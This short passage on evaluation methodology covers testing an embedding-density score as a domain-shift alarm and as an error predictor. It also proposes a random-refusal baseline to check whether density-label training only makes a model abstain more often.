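The hardest test depends on how the density score is used. A domain alarm could react to longer documents instead of a new subject, so controlling for length is especially important. The alarm does not need to catch associated errors if staff use it only to detect a change of domain. A retrieval system must catch them or have another way to check answers about familiar subjects. For a combined error predictor, the hardest test is an unseen task, as the earlier regression on token distances showed.

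Developers who still want to train a model on density labels should also compare it with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen refusals. Both models should give a best guess after each abstention, as in Zong and colleagues' test. If the density-trained model withholds no more wrong answers and no fewer right ones than the model trained on random refusals, training on density labels has only made it refuse more often.
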